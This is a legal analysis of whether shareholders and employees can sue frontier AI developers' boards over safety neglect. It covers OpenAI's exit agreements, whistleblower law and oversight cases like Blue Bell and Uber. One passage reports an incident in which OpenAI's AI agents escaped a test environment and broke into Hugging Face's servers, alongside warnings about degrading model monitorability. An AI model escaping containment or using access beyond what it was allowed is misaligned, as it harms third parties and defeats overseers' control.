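Investors could be pressing developers in private. They have some reason to, because they sell the developers' models to their own customers and would have to deal with the complaints. A supplier that is owed $110 billion also wants the developer to survive. The lack of public evidence of pressure is therefore only weak evidence that investors do nothing.

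### Suing the investor's own board

Pension funds own shares in Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all of which are publicly traded. These funds have no cloud contracts to protect, but an Amazon shareholder can bring a derivative suit only over harm to Amazon. Owning Amazon shares doesn't make someone a stockholder in Anthropic, so Anthropic's directors owe Amazon's shareholders no duties.

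An Amazon shareholder who sued Amazon's directors would have to show that they had acted in bad faith. If they had read several reports that Anthropic was neglecting safety and kept Amazon's stake anyway, they would answer that they had taken a business risk, the defence that worked for Citigroup's board. The shareholder would have a better case if Amazon itself had broken the law, for instance by selling access to a model it knew was illegal.

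She could also demand that Amazon, as a stockholder, bring a derivative suit against Anthropic's directors. Amazon's board could refuse because, on the figures above, the suit would cost more than it brought in.

Suits against an investor's board can still change how the investor behaves. In 2025 Alphabet settled a suit by shareholders who alleged that its directors had let it break competition law, and agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance. The suit concerned Alphabet's own conduct rather than that of a company it had invested in.

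Even finding out about the investment can be difficult. In *Adding it Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the SEC that year. Both sides had named only four of the eighteen relationships covered, including Amazon's but not Google's.

### Tesla's shareholders and xAI

The best-known suit by another company's shareholders over a frontier AI developer concerns xAI. In June 2024 shareholders of Tesla, the electric car maker that Elon Musk runs, sued him and Tesla's board. They claimed that Musk had breached his duty to Tesla by founding xAI and moving resources to it (Hawkins, *Tesla investors sue Elon Musk for launching a rival AI company*), and that the directors had done nothing to stop him (Tesla North, *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits*, 2026).

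Tesla had no stake in xAI at the time. Its shareholders alleged that Musk had built for himself an AI business that should have belonged to Tesla, and they wanted him to hand over his xAI shares. The lead plaintiffs were Rhode Island's public pension fund and a fund for bakers and Teamsters in Cleveland. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) also describes a separate suit by an investor, Michael Perry, who alleged that Musk had sold more than $7 billion of Tesla stock on inside information.

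The court never reached any of these claims, because Tesla moved to Texas. Foley's *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"* (2026) gives the dates. Tesla announced in April 2024 that it wanted to become a Texas corporation, with a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be filed in Texas courts. Shareholders filed three suits in Delaware on 24 May, 10 June and 13 June. Tesla's shareholders approved the move a few hours after the third suit was filed.

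On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three suits. The plaintiffs pointed out that they had followed Tesla's bylaws as they stood on the day they sued. David replied that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court, and that the plaintiffs had sued after Tesla announced the change. The plaintiffs also relied on a Delaware statute that preserves a company's existing liabilities when it moves to another state. David read it as settling which state's law applies to earlier events, not which court hears the case. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had misled shareholders before the vote, but they didn't claim that it had misled them about the bylaw.

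The investors asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the suits on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026), and the appeal appears to be pending. If it fails, they can try again in Texas, but that may be difficult. Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). In 2025, Tesla adopted a bylaw that requires a derivative plaintiff to hold 3% of its shares, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. A Texas judge might have to decide whether the bylaw applies to people who first sued before Tesla adopted it.

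The pension funds could sue Musk because he was a director of Tesla, but their suit couldn't hold anyone at xAI liable merely for being careless about safety there. If the funds won everything they asked for, Tesla would own a large part of Musk's AI business, and Tesla's shareholders would have more reason to want that business to grow.

In January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, which was already buying its batteries. xAI's merger with SpaceX then converted that stake into SpaceX stock. A Tesla shareholder could challenge the investment as a favour to Musk, but the claim would be over Tesla's losses rather than any harm to xAI.

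### When a parent's shareholders can sue for a subsidiary

Double derivative suits, like those that followed Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch, depend on a parent company's control of its subsidiary. That control lets the parent's board make the subsidiary sue the directors who harmed it. If the board can't decide fairly whether to sue, a shareholder of the parent may bring the subsidiary's claim herself.

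Suppose Amazon bought all of Tarn after the chlorine accident. Ruth Adler would lose her standing, but an Amazon shareholder could try to sue Tarn's old directors over the memos. The shareholder would need to show that at least half of Amazon's board couldn't fairly decide whether Tarn should sue. That would be hard, because Amazon's directors had nothing to do with the accident. If Amazon bought only 14.6% of Tarn, in non-voting shares, an Amazon shareholder couldn't bring the suit.

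Amazon's shareholders are in roughly that position at Anthropic. Microsoft's shareholders are in no better position at OpenAI, where Microsoft has a large minority stake but the foundation has control. The foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could bring a double derivative suit.

Of the three developers, only xAI has a parent with shareholders. SpaceX owns all of it, so a SpaceX shareholder could at least try to bring xAI's claims. The two companies are incorporated in different states, but that would not necessarily bar the suit. In *Sternberg v. O'Neil* (1988), a shareholder of GenCorp, an Ohio company, sued in Delaware over misconduct at its broadcasting subsidiary, RKO General, a Delaware corporation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Delaware courts could hear the claims against GenCorp too. The SpaceX shareholder's harder task would be to show that SpaceX's board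 couldn't fairly decide whether xAI should sue. Musk's control of SpaceX would help her show this if the claim was against him, but much less if it was against a former xAI director with no ties to him.

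## Employees and former employees who hold shares

Tarn's head of safety wrote the four memos, so she already knows what the directors received and when. In that respect she would make a better derivative plaintiff than Ruth Adler, who has to get those facts from the company. The head of safety has standing to sue if she has owned Tarn shares since before the directors ignored her.

A former employee who sues also has more to lose than a pension fund would. A former OpenAI engineer whose shares are worth $2 million at the company's $1.25 trillion valuation owns 0.00016% of it. If she brought the suit in the earlier examples, with its 10% chance of winning the company $150 million after legal fees, her expected gain would be $24. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing her shares would be an expected loss of $2,000.

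An employee who sues over safety is therefore acting on principle or out of anger, both of which can be strong motives. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him nearly $2 million. A former Uber engineer brought a derivative suit, *McElrath v. Kalanick*, against Uber's directors.

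### OpenAI's exit papers

The promise that Kokotajlo refused to make became public on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox described the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff. Piper wrote that the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned.

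At the time, OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, and its terms required anyone leaving to sign a release of claims within 60 days or forfeit even her vested units. Someone who signs a release normally gives up only the right to sue over past events. But OpenAI wrote the release and put the lifelong promises in the same document. Even an employee who had read her unit terms carefully when she joined could not have known what she would have to promise when she left.

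*Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the promises were unenforceable because one side can't normally add terms to a contract without giving something in return, and OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. The writer had seen press reports but not the contracts, and had not checked California law. The argument is plausible, but no court appears to have ruled on it, and few people would want to test it with most of their savings at stake.

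Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He also wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", which the blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes alongside Piper's reporting.

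Piper's second report, five days after the first, made it harder to believe that Altman had not known. He had signed the April 2023 documents of the holding company through which staff held their units, and those documents gave OpenAI broad power to take the units back. Other senior executives had signed the exit papers. Altman may not have read everything he signed, but the company had plainly used the threat of taking back units. In two cases Piper reviewed, it gave people only seven days to sign.

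### Control over who can sell

The holding company's documents also let OpenAI stop people from selling. No stock exchange listed the units, so staff could normally sell them only through tender offers that OpenAI arranged. Piper reported that OpenAI warned one former employee that people who did not sign the exit papers could not take part in future offers.

Exclusion from a tender offer is harder to challenge than cancellation of vested equity. A company that cancels vested equity takes something the holder owns, and she can sue to get it back, but a company usually has no duty to include her in a tender offer. If it excludes her, she could hold $2 million in equity for years without being able to sell any of it, while its value rose or fell.

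In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million in a tender offer but limited former employees to $2 million. After the report, OpenAI promised both groups the same limit.

### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and that it would stop enforcing the nondisparagement terms. The table lists what has changed since then.

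| Term in early 2024 | What OpenAI did about it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of vested units for refusing to sign | Said it had never cancelled any and never would | The units became stock in October 2025, and the agreements covering that stock are not public |
| Lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI | Released former staff, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and dropped the term from its standard papers | OpenAI could still negotiate such a promise with an individual |
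| Promise not to recruit former colleagues | Said it would not enforce it | No known change |
| Lower selling limits for former staff | Promised equal limits | OpenAI still decides when to hold a tender offer and on what terms |
| Confidentiality | Kept it | Still applies, subject to whistleblower law |

OpenAI wrote directly to former employees about their units and their nondisparagement terms, so a judge would probably hold it to those promises. Its promise of equal limits in tender offers is only a policy, which OpenAI could most likely drop before the next offer.

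In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, which VentureBeat printed in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked AI companies not to punish criticism about risk by interfering with anyone's vested equity. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board and to regulators, but did not ask for help with suing directors.

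### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees who made lawful reports.

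The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI.

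In a *Letter to OpenAI* that Senator Brian Schatz's office published, senators also asked Altman about the company's "safety and employment practices" and how it was meeting its public safety promises.

### SpaceX, xAI and Anthropic

SpaceX's terms in some ways went further than OpenAI's. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could buy back a former employee's vested shares within six months of her departure, whatever the reason. The company said it could pay $0 a share to anyone it had fired for cause. It could also ban current and former staff from tender offers if they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken its written policies. One former employee said people often did not know about the dishonesty condition when they first signed up to the system that managed their shares.

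A departing OpenAI employee knew she had to sign an agreement and stay quiet to keep her equity, but a SpaceX employee could not be sure where she stood, because the company would decide whether she had been dishonest. An engineer who kept a copy of a safety report for her lawyer might reasonably have worried that SpaceX would consider this dishonest. Some SpaceX staff had paid thousands of dollars in tax on their shares, so a ban on selling them could leave staff without the money to cover the tax.

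xAI's own terms from before its merger with SpaceX do not appear to be public. Before its listing, SpaceX moved a vesting date for staff from May to April, which people familiar with the matter expected to ease worries about how much stock they could sell, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). Now that the shares trade on an exchange, keeping someone out of a tender offer is a much weaker threat.

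Anthropic used nondisparagement terms too, though it says it never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He also said that Anthropic would not enforce old terms against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed such terms was free to disclose that they had.

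Anthropic's severance terms were much less of a threat than OpenAI's, because someone who turns down a severance agreement gives up extra money but keeps the shares she has earned. Anthropic's staff have also been able to sell shares on the open market since November, starting with 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026).

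### Silence and lost sales

None of these nondisparagement or confidentiality terms takes away a stockholder's standing, but they make a suit riskier. A derivative complaint is a public document that accuses named directors of acting in bad faith, so the company could argue that filing it breaks a promise not to criticise. A judge would probably reject that argument, since it would turn every nondisparagement term into a promise not to sue, but the stockholder would still have to pay a lawyer to contest it.

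Confidentiality is a bigger problem. Tarn's head of safety knows what her memos said, but she probably had no right to take copies home. Unless she had waived her inspection rights, as Daniel Grove did at JUUL, she could ask Tarn for copies under section 220, and she would know exactly which documents to request. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her from liability under trade-secret law if she reveals a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, so that the public can't read it. The company could still try to sue her for breach of contract.

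An employee who is excluded from a tender offer keeps her standing to sue because she remains a stockholder. Letting critics sell their shares could therefore reduce the number of potential plaintiffs.

A repurchase right is different because the company can use it to end an employee's ownership against her will. If a Delaware company with SpaceX's terms bought back all of an engineer's shares five months after she left, she would lose her standing under *Lewis v. Anderson*, even if she had already sued. She could argue that the company bought the shares only to end the lawsuit. *Lewis* makes an exception for mergers with that purpose, and a judge might extend it to a repurchase.

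### Releases and promises not to sue

A general release ends claims that belong to the person who signs it. An engineer who signs one can no longer sue her employer for unpaid wages, past discrimination, or broken promises about her equity.

She cannot release the company's claim against its directors, because she doesn't own it. If she could, the directors of Tarn could pay one friendly stockholder $10,000 to sign a release, and Adler and all the other stockholders would lose their share of a claim worth millions. For the same reason, a derivative settlement needs the judge's approval, and the other stockholders normally get notice and a chance to object first.

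But a person can promise not to bring the suit. The company's claim survives, and any other eligible stockholder can pursue it. The promise makes little difference at a listed company, where thousands of other people can sue. At a private company, if every employee with shares has made the promise and the investors have their own reasons not to sue, there may be nobody left to bring the claim.

A court would probably not enforce a promise that went this far. In the Fugue case, even a narrow promise by professional investors did not cover intentional harm. An employee who signed a standard form has a much better argument than those investors had, and every oversight claim alleges bad faith. The same objections should apply to a release of claims she might bring "derivatively". Piper does not seem to have reported an explicit promise of this kind in OpenAI's papers.

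Even a term that a court would refuse to enforce can deter employees from suing. An engineer who reads that she has given up all claims, "derivative or otherwise", may not ask a lawyer whether that is true, particularly if she thinks asking could cost her $2 million.

### What whistleblower law protects

Federal law gives employees a much stronger financial incentive to report to the SEC than to sue. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If the SEC collected $100 million from OpenAI for misleading investors about safety, the engineer who reported the problem could receive at least $10 million, compared with the $24 she could expect from a derivative suit. She would not need to own any shares, and she could report anonymously through a lawyer.

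The SEC deals only with breaches of securities law. Releasing a dangerous model probably isn't a breach if the company has already told its investors the truth about it, though lying to them about it may be.

Protection against being fired has more gaps. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC awards, protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an engineer who tells only her manager is not covered. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers internal reports, but mainly at listed companies. It also protects an employee who files or assists a legal proceeding about fraud against shareholders, the closest federal law comes to protecting a derivative plaintiff. Employees of Anthropic and SpaceX gained this protection in 2026, and OpenAI's employees will not have it until the company lists. Many oversight claims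 would not be covered anyway, because directors can ignore a danger without defrauding anyone.

California law covers most of the relevant staff. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, on the law's general rule: an employer can't fire a whistleblower for reporting to the government or inside the company, but can fire her for telling the press or a private organisation.

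The general rule concerns breaches of the law, and SB 53 adds some protection for warnings about "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the statute itself. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a sales engineer who saw an alarming test result might have no protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

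SB 53 may also help shareholders by requiring large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. At least once a quarter, a developer must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for anyone the report accuses. If this rule had applied to Tarn, its directors could hardly have claimed that they never saw a warning sent through the system. But like a board safety committee, the system would also have helped them answer a claim that they had no reporting system.

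### Bills before Congress

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect an employee who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would therefore cover lawful but dangerous decisions, which are the hardest for a shareholder to sue over. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest of the current proposals and note that it would stop employers from using contracts to force retaliation claims into private arbitration.

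In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Their version also covers contractors. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Congress does not appear to have agreed on a final text. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has a whistleblower section. Employees can't rely on any of these proposals yet.

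These laws and bills mainly protect people who report a problem to the authorities or to their own company. They do little for an engineer who brings a derivative suit, unless her employer punishes her for an earlier report. Even then, she has to prove that the report was the reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

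But the whistleblower and the plaintiff need not be the same person. Tarn's head of safety could report the chlorine problem to a regulator and leave the lawsuit to Adler. If the regulator then fined Tarn and published its findings, Adler would have a loss to sue over and much of the evidence she needed. This works only if the company has a shareholder like Adler who is willing to sue.

### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

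In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the dismissals became public on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident, disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

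OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

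Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in posts on X and in an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

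Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to the press about a new model that OpenAI might find harder to monitor.

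The disagreement over Korbak and Balesni is largely about whether there were clear rules to break. OpenAI says there were, while the letter describes an unprecedented investigation during which the company was still writing its policies. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidential information but nobody had worked out how they applied to an outside investigator the company had invited in. OpenAI has not published the policies or said what each person did, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

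Whoever is right, the law may not protect the researchers. Bullock, commenting before they published their letter, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. If there is no such law, Korbak would have been safer taking his concerns to California's attorney general than discussing them with METR, even though METR was there at OpenAI's request.

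The letter does not mention shares. If any of the three still own OpenAI stock, they did not lose standing to sue over what the directors did while they owned it when they lost their jobs. But OpenAI's lawyers would say that they wanted revenge. Under the test in *Youngman v. Tahmoush*, a judge deciding whether a derivative plaintiff can fairly represent the other shareholders may consider personal vindictiveness and any other lawsuit between the same parties. It would be easy to make that argument against a researcher who was also suing OpenAI over her dismissal, so a shareholder with no grievance might have a better chance.

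Korbak and colleagues addressed the letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board. They warned that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading" and urged OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that would make it worse. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when OpenAI reorganised in 2025. If OpenAI later suffered a large loss because of a model that it could not monitor, a shareholder could cite the letter as a red flag without having to request any company documents. She would still have to show that the directors had seen the letter and ignored it in bad faith, and they could reply that releasing such a model was a lawful business risk.

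## Oversight suits at other private companies, and at AI companies so far

In recent years, shareholders of at least two private companies have taken suits like Ruth Adler's as far as the Delaware Supreme Court. One owned stock in an ice-cream maker whose products killed three people, and the court let the suit continue. The other, a former Uber employee, sued over Uber's purchase of a startup full of former Google engineers and lost.

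### Blue Bell and the listeria outbreak

Blue Bell Creameries had no public shareholders. It had plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama and annual revenue of about $850 million, according to Foley's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*. In early 2015 its ice cream was contaminated with listeria, a bacterium that can kill people with weak immune systems, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran short of cash and had to accept a "highly dilutive rescue financing" (Mondaq, 2019), which shrank the existing shareholders' stakes.

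Jack Marchand, a Blue Bell stockholder, used section 220 to get company records, then sued the directors and two executives on the company's behalf. His case against the directors rested mostly on what was missing from the records. The board had no committee for food safety, no rule that managers must report on it and no regular time for discussing it. In the years before the outbreak, managers had received reports of contamination, but nothing in the minutes suggested that they told the board. The minutes did show that the directors heard some good news about food safety.

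Blue Bell's lawyers answered that the company had sanitation manuals, paid for outside audits and dealt with government inspectors. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights dismissed the suit in 2018. He thought Marchand was really complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, not that it had none. He also found that Marchand had failed the demand requirement, which meant disqualifying eight of the fifteen directors, because only seven could be disqualified.

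In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Slights, in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, by Atkins and Lockwood, summarises the opinion. The eighth director was W.J. Rankin, Blue Bell's retired finance chief. He owed his career to the Kruse family, which had run the company for decades and had also led a campaign that raised $450,000 for a local college to name a building after him. Strine doubted that Rankin could vote impartially on whether to sue Paul Kruse, the chief executive. Slights had been impressed that Rankin once voted against Kruse on who should chair the board, but Strine thought suing someone was a much bigger step.

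Strine also disagreed about the controls. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", and the plants' compliance with the rules did not mean that the directors were monitoring anything. Lawyers at the firm Paul Weiss took this to mean that a board that leaves compliance entirely to managers may have no oversight system (*Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties*, 2019).

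The case went to a trial that ended in late March 2026, eleven years after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) calls it the first trial of an oversight claim. Bloomberg Law expected the directors to win but reported that their testimony about how Blue Bell monitored warnings had "raised the court's eyebrows".

Shareholders of Meta, the listed company that owns Facebook, had gone to trial earlier, on 16 July 2025, claiming $8 billion, according to a September 2026 post by Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. But the parties settled on the second day, so the first oversight trial to run its full course was about a private company. This counts against the view that the duty of oversight has no force without public shareholders.

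### Uber's purchase of Otto

Uber is a closer match for an AI developer than Blue Bell is, because it was a private technology company with venture investors, a powerful founder and thousands of employees who held stock. Chief Justice Seitz's 2020 opinion in *McElrath v. Kalanick* sets out the shareholder's allegations.

In 2015 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, thought the company was falling dangerously behind on self-driving cars. Uber recruited Anthony Levandowski, the engineering manager of Google's self-driving project. In January 2016 Levandowski founded Otto while still working for Google, then left and hired more than a dozen of his former colleagues. Weeks later Uber agreed on terms to buy Otto, which allegedly had no real operations and ran from Levandowski's house.

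Uber and its lawyers hired Stroz Friedberg, a firm that examines computers for evidence, to check whether Otto's staff had taken Google's secrets. In early April Stroz reported that some of them had "substantial files" of confidential Google information and had tried to delete more just before their interviews. Uber's general counsel knew this by 10 April and told Kalanick of serious reservations about buying Otto.

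The next day Uber's five directors met and approved the purchase. According to the complaint, Kalanick did not tell them what Stroz had found, and none of them asked to see the report. One of the five, Bill Gurley of Benchmark, later testified that they had discussed the checks and gone ahead "because the due diligence was okay".

Google found out when a supplier accidentally emailed it drawings, meant for Uber, of a circuit board that looked like Google's own design. Google sued in February 2017, and Uber settled by giving it stock worth $245 million.

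Lenza McElrath, a stockholder and former Uber employee, sued the directors while Uber was still private. He argued that they should not have trusted Kalanick on anything involving other people's secrets. Copyright suits had shut down one of Kalanick's earlier companies, and Uber had used the Greyball software to deceive officials. The purchase agreement also protected Levandowski against claims over past misconduct, as long as he admitted it to Stroz. McElrath thought this protection should have alarmed any director.

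McElrath had to disqualify six of the eleven directors on the board when he sued, but he succeeded only with Kalanick. Seitz accepted that the board had "approved a flawed transaction", but the directors had heard a presentation, asked questions and discussed the risk that Google would sue. McElrath didn't allege that Kalanick had a history of lying to them. At worst they had been careless, and Uber's charter shielded them from damages for that.

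McElrath also argued that John Thain, a director Kalanick had appointed during a fight over control of Uber, would never vote to sue Kalanick. He quoted a governance expert who said Thain seemed to have walked in wearing a "Team Travis" button. Seitz called this "hearsay and hyperbole". Counting Thain, six directors could fairly decide whether Uber should sue, and McElrath lost because he had never asked them to.

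McElrath's claim was about one purchase rather than years of neglect, but he had to prove the same bad faith as in an oversight claim. The directors were safer because Kalanick had told them less. If the general counsel had shown them Stroz's findings on 11 April and they had approved the deal without discussing them, McElrath would have had a much stronger case. A chief executive who told an AI developer's board that frightening test results were "okay" would protect its directors in the same way.

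### What those shareholders had

Teligent, a formerly listed drug company, went bankrupt, and the administrator of its bankruptcy plan sued former directors and officers for failing to oversee compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let most of the claims go ahead (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025) calls the suit a "rare direct action". The administrator controlled the company's claims, so he didn't have to get past a board.

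In August 2026 Boeing's shareholders lost a second oversight suit, brought after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, report that the court dismissed every claim with prejudice, so the shareholders can't amend the complaint and try again. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith is still hard to show, even after an event that makes headlines and even for shareholders who have company records.

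| Case | Company | Plaintiff's holding | Source of information | Trigger | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Marchand* (2019) | Blue Bell, private | Stock | Board minutes and other company records | Listeria, three deaths and a full recall | Suit continued; trial ended in March 2026 |
| *McElrath* (2020) | Uber, private when he sued | Stock; he was a former employee | Deal papers, Stroz's final report and testimony from another lawsuit | Google's lawsuit and the $245 million settlement | Dismissed because he had not asked the board to sue |
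| *Giuliano* (2025) | Teligent, bankrupt | None; he administered the bankruptcy plan | Probably the company's own files | Failures to comply with FDA rules | Most claims continued |
| *Boeing* (2026) | Boeing, listed | Stock | Company records | Panel blowout in January 2024 | Dismissed with prejudice |

Both successful plaintiffs sued over a rule the company had to follow to sell its product at all. A private company's shareholder won and a listed company's shareholders lost, so whether a company was listed didn't decide the outcome.

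Marchand needed the minutes to prove what the board had not discussed. Delaware still lets stockholders inspect minutes, so a stockholder in an AI developer could build the same kind of case today, unless she had signed away her inspection rights, as Daniel Grove did at JUUL. But she would probably find more discussion of safety in the minutes than Marchand did. A developer with a safety committee that meets and takes notes has already fixed the worst defect in Blue Bell's oversight.

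She would also have less help from outsiders. State and federal inspectors had visited Blue Bell's plants and recorded what they found, and McElrath could quote sworn testimony from other people's earlier lawsuits. California's SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections of AI developers, and the state doesn't have to publish the incident reports it receives from them.

Blue Bell's shareholders could see that they had lost money when the company nearly failed, and they could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI employees own shares that have mostly risen in value, and the company occasionally lets them sell some. Selling is much easier than suing for an employee who is worried about how the directors are handling safety.

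McElrath is better evidence against the scarcity argument than Marchand in one respect. Like many OpenAI shareholders, he was a former employee, and he found a well-known shareholder law firm, Grant & Eisenhofer, to represent him. He sued even though the amount at stake was small for Uber, roughly a third of 1% of the company's value at the time. He lost because he couldn't show what the directors knew.

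### How often shareholders of private companies sue

Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the best count is old. *The New Look of Shareholder Litigation* (Thompson and Thomas, 2004) covers every corporate complaint filed in the Court of Chancery's main branch in 1999 and 2000. Of the 137 derivative complaints, 108 were about listed companies, 26 were about private ones, and three could not be classified.

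Several shareholders often sue over the same event. Counting each dispute once leaves 83 cases, 56 at listed companies and 25 at private ones. Private companies accounted for 30% of the disputes, so they don't seem to lack plaintiffs. But Delaware has far more private companies than listed ones, so the rate per company was much lower for private companies.

The 56 disputes at listed companies produced nearly two complaints each, because law firms compete to file first. The 25 disputes at private companies produced 26 complaints, so if the person who sued had chosen not to, there was usually no other plaintiff to bring the case.

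Of the 83 suits in Thompson and Thomas's study, 16 concerned poor financial records or a failure to supervise and three concerned misleading statements, for a total of 19. Their figure for financial records and misleading statements at listed companies alone is also 19, so apparently none of the 25 private companies faced a suit of this kind, though they don't say so. The private companies' shareholders sued over insiders who had enriched themselves or majority owners who had squeezed out the minority.

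That supports a narrower version of the scarcity argument. Shareholders of private companies do sue when someone has taken money that should have been theirs, but hardly ever because the board wasn't paying attention. The sample is small and predates *Marchand*, which made oversight claims look more winnable.

These shareholders did fairly well when they sued. Thompson and Thomas's companion article, *The Public and Private Faces of Derivative Lawsuits*, reports that about 30% of all the derivative suits brought some relief to the company or its shareholders. At private companies, nine of 25 suits (36%) did, according to Davis's *The Forgotten Derivative Suit* (2008).

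Davis collected 294 derivative cases about Delaware companies in which a court issued an opinion between January 2000 and March 2007. He classed 58 as involving closely held firms, meaning those with a small number of active owners, investors, relatives and employees. Shareholders won at least something in 32 of the 56 that dealt with a substantive issue. Another 152 cases concerned wrongdoing by the company itself, including oversight failures. Shareholders got past dismissal in only 26 of these and lost in 86.

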